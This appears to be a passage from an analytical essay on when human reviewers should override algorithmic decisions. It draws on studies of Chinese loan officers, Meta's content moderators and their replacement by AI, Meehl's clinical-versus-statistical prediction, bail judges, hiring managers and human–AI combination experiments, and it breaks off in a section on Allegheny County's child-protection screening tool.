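At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, staff made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought loan officers back to make the final decision on the AI's recommendations. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer make up for risky borrowers by charging them more. Competition was also pushing the company towards customers for whom *soft information* mattered more. Soft information is knowledge that is hard to put into data fields, such as whether a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit is believable.

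*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 credit lines that 24 officers approved in 2024. For each application, the AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns the case at random to an officer, who talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer must then write down the reasons for every decision, so disagreeing with the AI takes little more paperwork than agreeing, unlike in the Polish job centres.

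Officers often used this freedom. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. They set credit lines averaging about 162,000 yuan, compared with the AI's 127,000, and interest rates averaging 14.5%, compared with its 18.2%. They rarely refused anyone the AI had approved, so most of their outright reversals were low-side overrides.

Chen and colleagues estimate that officers added an average of 0.209% of the amount borrowed to the profit on each loan, with a median of 0.177%. Officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans, and their worst decisions lost much more than their best ones gained.

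The average is too sensitive to the study's assumptions to show whether the officers were worth having. In the December 2025 version, it was about −0.5%, with a median near zero. The main change in the April 2026 version is the interest rate assumed for loans that the AI would have refused. It now assumes that the company would have lent this money to other people at the previous month's average rate. This lowers the average rate credited to the AI from 18.2% to 16.4%, and the officers now do better than the AI on average.

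Chen and colleagues also assume that a borrower given half the credit limit would have drawn half as much, and this assumption matters as much as the first. In an example from the appendix, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 under the AI's limit, so they estimate that the AI's terms would have earned 3,491 yuan. They credit the officer with the difference, which is 2.44% of the loan.

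But 3,491 yuan on a loan of 50,000 is a return of 7.0%, while the officer's return was 5.9%. If the borrower would have drawn 100,000 anyway, as the AI's limit allowed, the AI's terms would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer would have cost the company 1.05% of the loan. Chen and colleagues think this unrealistic, because borrowers with higher limits do draw more. The officer's lower rate may also have kept a customer who would otherwise have gone to a competitor. We can't tell from the profit data what the borrower would have done under the AI's terms.

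### What made officers better or worse

Comparisons between loans are more reliable than the average because the same assumptions apply to every loan. The table gives Chen and colleagues' estimates of how much the officer's contribution to profit rose or fell when each condition was present, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. The last two columns split the year at 1 July 2024, when the company changed how it evaluated officers.

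| Condition | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer discussed the business's prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
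| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Soft information helped. One officer recorded that a borrower's son was willing to pay part of the interest, and another that a rise in debt came from renovating a family home and that the work was finished. The AI's data probably included neither fact.

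Sharing a home province with the borrower was associated with a large loss, even though it could have helped for the same reason, since an officer might know the local businesses or have a better sense of whom to trust. The loss suggests leniency towards people from home.

The company deliberately created some of the pressure to approve by putting up a large screen in the meeting room that showed each officer's progress in real time. Officers made 41% of the loans when they had approved fewer that day than was typical at the same point in the previous week, and those loans did worse. Unlike naviHealth's case managers, who said their employer penalised them for disagreeing with the AI, these officers faced no such penalty. But a target for approvals also narrows discretion, because a refusal doesn't count towards it.

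Chen and colleagues attribute the results for borrowers with other loans, and for repeated document requests, to algorithm aversion, which is distrust of a model that performs better than the person does. One officer, citing over a decade in the job, told them that officers had "better judgement than the model". Complexity explains the result for borrowers with other loans equally well, because the AI can weigh several debts at once more easily than an officer can in half an hour, even an officer who trusts it.

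The document requests are even harder to interpret. A careful reviewer would ask to see a bank statement that the software has already read, and Cigna's doctors had no time for that kind of check. Officers may also have asked for documents mainly in cases that already looked odd. When Chen and colleagues included all the conditions in one calculation, the estimated loss from these requests fell to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

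All these effects are small compared with the variation between loans, which has a standard deviation of about 6.2 points. Each condition on its own explains about 2% or less of that variation.

### When bad loans began to count

Until July 2024, the company did not formally consider the quality of an officer's loans. It then began to base half of each evaluation on the number of loans approved and half on the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months.

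Afterwards, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the loss from shared origins shrank by about four fifths. One would expect both changes if officers had started to look harder for useful facts and do fewer favours. W in the override threshold had risen because a mistaken low-side override now carried a penalty.

Other problems got worse. The loss associated with being behind colleagues grew, perhaps because approvals still made up half the evaluation. So did the losses on borrowers with other loans and on loans approved at peak hours, which had shown no loss in the first half of the year. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who were more anxious about quality relied less on the AI and tired more quickly. An employer that makes reviewers responsible for their mistakes may therefore also need to give them fewer cases.

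The new evaluation may not have caused all of this. Every officer came under it on the same day, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated the loan officers' department from the one that recruits borrowers. The two had shared a manager whose main interest was volume, so the separation alone could have reduced favours. The study also leaves out loans with drawings that were not yet due, and these are more likely to date from the second half of the year.

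### Disagreeing at the right time

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) used a field experiment to study which disagreements between human evaluators and an algorithm improve loan decisions. The evaluators and the algorithm assessed applications together under four conditions. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either could or could not see the algorithm's rationale. Overall, people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

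Lu explained the result in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, a 2026 interview in Arizona State University's ASU News. The algorithm was already very accurate, and the improvement came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons seemed to contradict one another. Seeing the reasons did not make them disagree much more often, but it helped them choose which recommendations to override.

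According to the article's introduction, loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations. This loosely describes an experiment that varied what evaluators could see, so it doesn't show that telling staff to be more sceptical would help, and Lu's warning about excessive disagreement suggests that it could do harm. The result also differs from that of the innovation screening study described earlier, in which written rationales made evaluators more likely to go along with the AI. An explanation may help mainly when it gives the reviewer a way to notice that something is wrong, which a fluent paragraph that always sounds consistent would not do.

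Lu also said that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. This matters to applicants because most measures of a lender's success don't count wrongful refusals.

### The applicants who were refused

Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $5,000 if the borrower defaults. Lending is then profitable only if the chance of default is below one in six. Suppose also that of 100 applicants who pass the score, 90 would repay and 10 would default. If the bank lends to all of them, it makes $40,000.

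Now suppose an officer refuses 20 of the 100, of whom 5 would have defaulted. The default rate falls from 10% to 6.25%, and profit rises to $50,000. The officer's high-side overrides succeeded by both measures, yet 15 of the 20 people refused would have repaid. Both figures would be the same if the officer had picked those 20 partly by race.

Judging officers only by default rate can also reward them for reducing the bank's profit. If the officer refuses another 20 people, of whom only 2 would have defaulted, the default rate falls again, to 5%, but profit drops to $42,000. The Chinese company therefore has a good reason to keep counting approvals as well as defaults, despite the pressure that causes.

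Privacy law bars that company from keeping information about applicants it refuses. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing data doesn't affect their comparison, since officers seldom refused anyone the AI had approved, and where both refused there was no difference to measure. That seems right for profit, but without those records nobody could make the comparisons the OCC asks for. The officers' leniency towards people from their own province shows up in the profits on approved loans, but any corresponding harshness towards people from elsewhere would have been lost with the records of refused applicants.

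Profit also leaves out some of what happens to approved borrowers. Few of the company's customers fail to repay their loans, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and partly because debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives, acquaintances and business partners to shame the borrower into paying. If an officer approves a loan against the AI's advice and the borrower's family repays it under that pressure, the override counts as a success.

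A lender could learn more about the people it turns away by approving a small random share of them and seeing who repays. To test both the model and its staff, it would have to include applicants with failing scores and applicants an officer refused despite passing scores. Some of these loans would lose money, and the lender would have to accept those losses as a cost of the test.

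## How tightly are content moderators held, compared with the classifiers they check?

A social media company can't check a moderator's decision to remove a post against a later outcome, as a lender can eventually check an override against the borrower's repayments. It instead has a second employee decide what the moderator should have done. The moderator's score measures agreement with that official answer, and two former Facebook moderators say they lost their jobs over their scores. Managers of the software that sends moderators their posts decide in advance how many mistakes to accept from it, and nobody holds it to an official answer on each post.

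### From a score to a decision

Suppose someone posts a video of a street fight. A classifier, a model trained to recognise content that breaks a particular rule, scores how likely the video is to break the rule on graphic violence. The company might remove everything that scores above 0.95, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human moderator, and leave the rest up unless a user reports it.

If the scores are accurate, three in every hundred posts that score 0.97 break no rule, and the company removes them anyway. Managers accepted those mistakes when they chose the threshold. Moderators get the posts with middling scores, which are the hardest to judge, so a moderator who was as good as the classifier would make more mistakes.

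Each flag or user report creates a job that waits in a queue. *QUEST* (2021), a paper on simulating these queues, says that Facebook's reviewers took from a few seconds to many minutes per job. According to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), companies save time by grouping near-identical posts and using software to find the part of a video that might break a rule. A moderator who sees only ten seconds of a fight may miss the news commentary that follows.

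*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) is the fullest early account of the content moderator's job. The New York University report is based largely on interviews with former moderators. Facebook would not let Barrett visit a moderation site. At the time, users and software flagged more than three million items a day, and about 15,000 people, most employed by contractors, reviewed them. A moderator clicked "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing" and chose a reason from a long menu.

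Christopher Gray, who worked for a contractor in Dublin, said he had 30 to 60 seconds for each item and got through 600 to 800 in a shift. Facebook said its contractors enforced no quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as long as they needed. Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics, said his target was 60 to 80 posts a day while he worked in Facebook's own building, where he could consult its regional experts. After his employer moved him to another building, the target rose to 350. That cut his time per post from at least six minutes to less than 90 seconds, and he said the quality of decisions fell. Gray was suing Facebook when he spoke to Barrett and Zaicev was considering it, so neither was a neutral witness. But if Zaicev's figures are right, the time limit came from management and not from the difficulty of the posts.

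Disagreeing with the classifier seems to have taken these moderators no extra effort, since "ignore" and "delete" each took one click. In that respect they were freer than the Polish counsellors, but they could not depart from the rulebook or from an auditor's reading of it.

### Scoring the moderator

Facebook generally set its moderation sites a goal of 98% accuracy, judged by quality auditors who rechecked moderators' decisions. Moderators also had individual accuracy ratings. Gray and another Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, told Barrett they were let go because their ratings had slipped to the mid-90s.

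Auditors graded the reason as well as the decision. Suppose a moderator makes 1,000 decisions, wrongly removes or leaves up 20 posts, and in another 30 cases makes the right decision but picks a different reason from the auditor. The moderator's rating is 95%, although 98% of the decisions were right. Giving the wrong reason does matter to a user who wants to know which rule they broke, but it is a smaller mistake than removing the wrong post.

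The official answer could also be doubtful. Gray once deleted an image of a baby lying limp with an adult's foot on its chest, which he thought showed a violent death. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead, restored the image and marked Gray wrong. Clifford Jeudy, a moderator in Tampa, estimated that he got two thirds of his "errors" overturned by disputing them. At that rate, a moderator first scored at 94% would finish at 98%, so the rating partly measured willingness to argue. Disputes could also turn hostile, and in 2019 the technology magazine The Verge reported that an auditor in Phoenix had started bringing a gun to work after colleagues threatened him.

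*Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) points out that auditors' judgements are subjective too, and that it is hard to keep independent reviewers consistent. If two equally good auditors would agree on only 95% of posts, a moderator as skilled as either of them would score about 95% and miss the target. The 95% is an assumption, but a company could measure the real agreement rate by giving two auditors the same posts. Any target above that rate penalises moderators for differences between auditors.

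This kind of scoring raises the penalty for a mistaken override, which is part of the override threshold. It counts an override as mistaken if the auditor would have decided differently, so moderators who want to keep their jobs have to predict the auditor's decision.

### Scoring the system

Barrett notes that in November 2018 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that moderators got over 10% of their decisions wrong. That is hard to reconcile with a goal of 98% accuracy. Either most sites fell far short of the goal, or their auditors counted fewer mistakes than Zuckerberg did.

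Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes the *precision* of its enforcement as a whole, which is the share of removals that were correct. To estimate it, Meta has people label each post in a sample of those it has acted on as violating or not. It sometimes uses two labellers, with a third to settle disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at the end of June 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

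| | One moderator (Barrett's account, 2020) | Meta's enforcement as a whole (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Agreement with an auditor on decision and reason | Share of removals that were correct |
| Level | Goal of 98% for each site | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram |
| Who settles the answer | A quality auditor, subject to dispute | Labellers, sometimes two and a tiebreaker |
| If the figure is too low | Dismissal, according to two former moderators | No published target to miss |

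The 98% and 91% in this table measure different things, so they don't show that Meta demands more of people than of machines. The 98% refers to accuracy across all of a moderator's decisions, while the 91% is precision, the share of removals that were correct, whether made by people or machines. Precision ignores posts left up. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 flagged posts, of which 100 break a rule. The moderator removes 90 of these and 10 harmless posts, and misses the other 10. That is 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so the moderator's accuracy is 98%, but only 90 of the 100 removals were correct, so precision is 90%.

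The last row shows a clearer difference. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and explain how they calculated them, but not to set a target beforehand. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper, three Meta employees argue that companies therefore cannot miss a target (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026). They add that the law doesn't define "accuracy", so a company could define it as the share of decisions not overturned after user complaints, and raise that share by rejecting more complaints.

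One proposed check compares a company's error target with the number of removals it reverses on appeal. Suppose a company aims for no more than 3% of its removals to be wrong, removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. By its own judgement, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. The company has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes. A low number of reversals wouldn't show that the company had met its target, because many people never appeal.

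The check needs a target that the company set in advance, and EU law doesn't require one. There would be plenty of reversals to use in the check. According to European Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the law's first two years, and platforms overturned about 30% of them.

Meta prefers to report its mistakes as a share of everything people post. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items users produced in a quarter. One removal in ten could still be wrong, because Meta removes so little of what is posted: less than 1% in the third quarter of 2025, according to a Meta statement quoted by Social Media Today. If users posted 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million items.

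Meta disclosed in the same report that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025. A moderator whose error rate doubled from 2% to 4% would have had a rating close to those for which Gray and Burke say they lost their jobs.

### Do detailed rules reduce error, or only disagreement?

Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's policy team, told Barrett that the company's rules were meant to remove as much discretion as possible from moderators. Specific rules, she said, let the company apply its policies to billions of posts a day. Without them, a post could stay up or come down depending on whether a reviewer in Dublin or one in Manila got it. When a detailed rule is wrong, the company can also correct it for everyone at once.

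But moderators can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose moderators follow a detailed rule 98% of the time, but for 8 posts in every 100 the rule gives a result that the people who wrote it would reject. Suppose also that under brief guidance, each moderator would independently get 10% of posts wrong.

| | Brief guidance | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two moderators agree | 82% | 96% |
| Decisions that are wrong | 10% | 9.7% |
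| Wrong decisions a second moderator would correct | 90% | 20% |

The detailed rule removes most of the disagreement between moderators but almost none of the error. It also makes appeals much less useful, because a second moderator with the same rule usually repeats the mistake. The example makes brief guidance look better than it would be in practice, because real moderators tend to find the same posts difficult, and a better detailed rule would do much better than this one.

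In 2016, Facebook took down "Napalm Girl", the Pulitzer-winning photograph of a naked nine-year-old fleeing an explosion in Vietnam. A moderator who removed it was following the rules on nudity and child exploitation. After a public outcry, Facebook restored the photograph and created an exception for newsworthy content. The official answer also changes when policy does. Before March 2019, Facebook's rules banned white supremacy but allowed praise of white nationalism, so deleting such praise counted as an error until the policy changed and made it the correct decision.

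An audit can't detect a bad rule if the auditors use it too. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the automated system, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a policy in the same way, measured accuracy rises and fewer appeals succeed. Labellers' training can also affect the measurements. Measured views of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of all views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

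A company could test whether a detailed rule reduces error by giving the same posts to two groups of moderators, one with the full rulebook and one with only a statement of its purpose. The people who wrote the policy would then judge the decisions without knowing which group made each one. Agreement between moderators wouldn't show whether the rule reduced error.

### One cartoon and 215 appeals

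In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest in which three officers beat a figure on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank covering criminal organisations. These banks store digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have already judged, so that software can find and remove copies.

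The case reached the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review some of its moderation decisions. According to the board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta said that a human reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake, but also that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this type. The decision does not establish whether two reviewers made the same mistake, the safeguard failed, or the safeguard did not exist when the image was added.

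Of the people whose copies Meta removed, 215 appealed and 210 (98%) succeeded. The Colombian user's appeal failed because Meta kept the post down under a different rule, on violence and incitement. After the Board took the case, Meta accepted that the cartoon broke neither rule and reversed all the remaining removals. Every removal had therefore been wrong, including those that nobody appealed. There was no way to know whether the insurers' unchallenged denials were also wrong.

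The reviewers who handled the appeals were free to reverse removals based on the bank, and nearly all of them did. But a successful appeal restored only one copy of the image, which stayed in the bank, so the software kept removing other copies. The reversals set off an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the Colombian post came down. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not taken the image out of the bank.

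The reviewers therefore had discretion over individual posts but not over the bank entry that kept producing the mistakes. There is a similar imbalance if accuracy ratings weight every decision equally, because wrongly adding an image to a bank then lowers a moderator's rating no more than wrongly removing one post. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the number of removals, saying the figure would not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

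The Oversight Board recommended that Meta re-examine any banked image with many successful appeals, limit the time it takes to remove a bad entry, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that teams that couldn't already flag these images for another review were building ways to do so, and that it was testing a sweep triggered by patterns in appeals. These measures would give appeal reviewers, collectively, some influence over the bank.

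### Replacing the moderators

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and give more of the work to advanced AI systems. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those contractors. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that by June, Meta said AI was doing half of its content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. The 90% in Hutchinson's headline refers to staff rather than workload.

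TikTok also announced that it would lay off hundreds of moderators as it moved to AI, according to the Turkish news report *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reported in November that dismissed workers were fighting back.

The platforms have a good case on speed and coverage. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. It also says that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught.

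The work also harms moderators. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 19 American moderators reported spending an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, and 17 of them had reviewed child abuse. In 2020, Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to a $52 million settlement with moderators who said the work had traumatised them. It also gave moderators optional tools to blur images or mute sound. These tools make the job easier to bear, but a moderator who mutes a video may miss sound that explains it. Software can process the whole video without exposing a person to it, but people will still have to look at some of these posts to check its decisions.

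Meta tests each new system against its most experienced reviewers and deploys it once it consistently outperforms current methods, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). In November, Meta said its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). If people still made the wrong call in one case in ten, as Zuckerberg estimated in 2018, the AI would be wrong in 8.7% of cases. That would count as an improvement for the AI, but a moderator with the same error rate would have fallen far short of the old 98% accuracy goal.

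Replacing a reviewer with a more accurate one makes sense even if neither reaches 98% accuracy, but by the same reasoning, 98% seems an odd standard for human reviewers. Meta also says that each model must meet specific accuracy benchmarks before deployment and that it monitors the models continuously afterwards. It has not published the benchmarks, so they may be stricter than the comparison with people.

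Some Meta employees describe the change very differently. Harrison Dupré reports that they told the Guardian the AI handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. They also said users now find it harder to reach anyone who can fix a mistake. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Meta rejects the claim that its moderation is dysfunctional. The employees' examples can't establish an error rate, and Meta's averages could hide poor results in particular languages. Publishing precision for each language would help settle the dispute.

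Agarwal and colleagues write that within a given area, automated systems now decide essentially every case unless the law requires a person to do so, and people mostly measure the results. Meta says people will still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

There appears to be no public evidence that Meta or TikTok grades moderators against AI-generated labels. Meta describes using experienced reviewers as the standard for testing its AI. However, it said in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure how much violating content people see, a job human labellers had done. If a company scored its moderators against AI labels, the score would be an adherence target like naviHealth's, and moderators would lose points for correctly overruling the AI.

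## When is it right to limit a reviewer's discretion?

Penalising staff for overruling a machine does little harm if most of their overrides are mistakes. In one large American city, about 90% of bail judges got worse results by departing from a risk score than they would have by following it. Psychologists had reached a similar conclusion about experts decades earlier, but they also identified a well-known exception.

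### The broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what someone will do. A clinician weighs the facts informally, while a formula combines them by fixed steps. Meehl considered only questions with a few possible answers, and he assumed that the clinician and the formula had the same facts. He concluded that under these conditions the formula would never do worse than the clinician.

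One of his examples dated from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who had appeared before the Illinois parole board. Burgess checked each man for 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and predicted that anyone with at least ten would keep to his parole. His predictions were correct for 86% of the men he expected to succeed and 51% of those he expected to fail. One prison psychiatrist was correct for 85% of expected successes and 30% of expected failures, and another was correct for 80% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula always produced a prediction.

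*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) says that later research mostly supports Meehl. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compiled 136 comparisons between formulas and people. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 46% of them, people were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close.

Meehl accepted that a clinician might know something the formula didn't include. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Meehl accepted such exceptions provided that somebody counted how often they turned out to be right, because people also think they have found an exception when they haven't.

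Suppose the formula predicts that the professor will go to the cinema on each of 1,000 Fridays and is right on 900. On ten of the other 100, he has a broken leg. A friend who overrides the formula on those ten Fridays raises the number of correct predictions to 910. But suppose the friend also overrides it on 33 other Fridays because the professor sounds tired, and tiredness makes no difference to whether he goes. He goes on 30 of them, so the friend gains 3 correct predictions and loses 30. The total falls to 883, below the formula's 900, even though the friend was right about every broken leg.

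Recht considers the contest between clinicians and formulas close to rigged in the formula's favor. Among people with the same recorded facts, let r be the share for whom the event happens. Let the error of a prediction p be (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The group's average error is r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p², which is lowest when p = r. So if predictions are judged by their average error, a clinician with the same facts can at best match a formula that predicts r.

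This argument holds only if the future resembles the past and the reviewer and the formula have the same facts. The reviewer may have a fact that the formula lacks, such as that someone has broken a leg. And when a formula has been in use for a long time, the circumstances it was based on have often changed. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

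### Judges who overrode a risk score

Bail judges are a good test of Meehl's claim when the law gives them a single, measurable aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) examines a city where judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended. A points-based tool rated each defendant and recommended release or detention. Across 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

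A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Comparing judges with the tool is difficult because the tool would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody can observe what those people would have done. If Angelova and colleagues had considered only the extremes, in which all or none of the jailed defendants would have behaved, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool.

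Angelova and colleagues got a more useful answer from the court's rota, which matched judges to defendants more or less by chance within a shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Suppose that among defendants below a certain score, one judge releases 80%, of whom 12% misbehave, and another releases 90%, of whom 13% misbehave. If that trend continues, a judge who released everyone below the score would see 14% misbehave, and so would the tool if it released them all. The researchers fitted a line like this to all the judges' results for each of a range of scores. The method assumes that the line stays straight, but at the lower scores at least one judge usually released everyone, so the line didn't have to extend far.

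They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and other ways of fitting the lines put the share between 87% and 98%. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the court had followed the scores and released the same number of people.

The study also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, but this figure is much less secure, since the other methods gave anything from 41% to 92%. Money bail may explain much of the result. Judges demanded money in about 47% of cases, although the tool never recommended it, and those defendants went free only if they could pay. When Angelova and colleagues counted only releases without money bail, nearly all judges still did worse than the tool, but only 8% did worse than chance.

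The 10% who beat the tool amount to about six judges. They overrode it roughly as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar records, so they seem to have made better use of facts that the tool lacked. They also generally narrowed the tool's gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, while the weaker judges widened it. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so luck can't explain all the differences between judges.

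Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Soon after hearing the case of someone arrested for serious violence while on release, they became more likely to jail unrelated, low-risk defendants. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Fear of blame could have the same effect, and Albright's Kentucky results suggest that judges respond to how a decision might hurt them. If fear was the cause, protecting judges from blame might improve their decisions without reducing their discretion.

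### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for the same kind of low-skilled service job. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. After a firm adopted the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. Managers saw the ratings but could still choose whom to hire.

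Hoffman and colleagues counted one violation for each better-rated applicant a manager passed over when hiring someone. They divided the total by the largest number possible for that group of applicants to get the manager's exception rate. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager hired the yellow applicant over two greens, which makes two violations. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate in the study was 22%.

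Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, they should have ended up with better workers. They might have been accepting shorter service in return for higher productivity, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the firms that measured hourly output.

The firms didn't assign exception rates at random, and Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who had turned down an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. Even if the result is right, it shows only that managers who make many exceptions do worse than those who make few, not that a manager should make none.

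Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a firm could cap the number of exceptions its managers make. A cap would work well if managers gave up their weakest exceptions first, but a manager who wants to hire a friend's son may save an exception for him. In the bail courts, a cap would have been a poor way to single out weak judges, because the best judges overrode the tool about as often as the rest.

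### When people and AI decide together

Judges and hiring managers may be unusual, but experiments in many other fields point in a similar direction. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

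The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI did better alone. Adding the person made the AI's results worse by 0.54 when the AI was better, but when the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46.

In one set of experiments, people used the same screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time, both to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly and reached 69% with the AI, so an employer would have done better to use the AI alone. For birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, freedom to override the AI can help in one job and do harm in another, even when the AI is equally accurate in both.

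"Whichever was better" is a demanding standard, because the experimenters learned which was better only from the results, while an employer has to choose beforehand. Picking the higher of two uncertain averages also tends to set the standard slightly too high.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with those of 2024, so this isn't good evidence that combinations have got worse. The researchers checked only small samples of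 the agents' work themselves.

Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The poor average is therefore mainly evidence against having a less accurate person reconsider every answer, and we can infer little from it about people who handle only the cases or parts of a case that suit them.

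### Screeners who saw past a wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe what reviewers do when a score is wrong. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will report the child again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wants to close the call needs a supervisor's approval.

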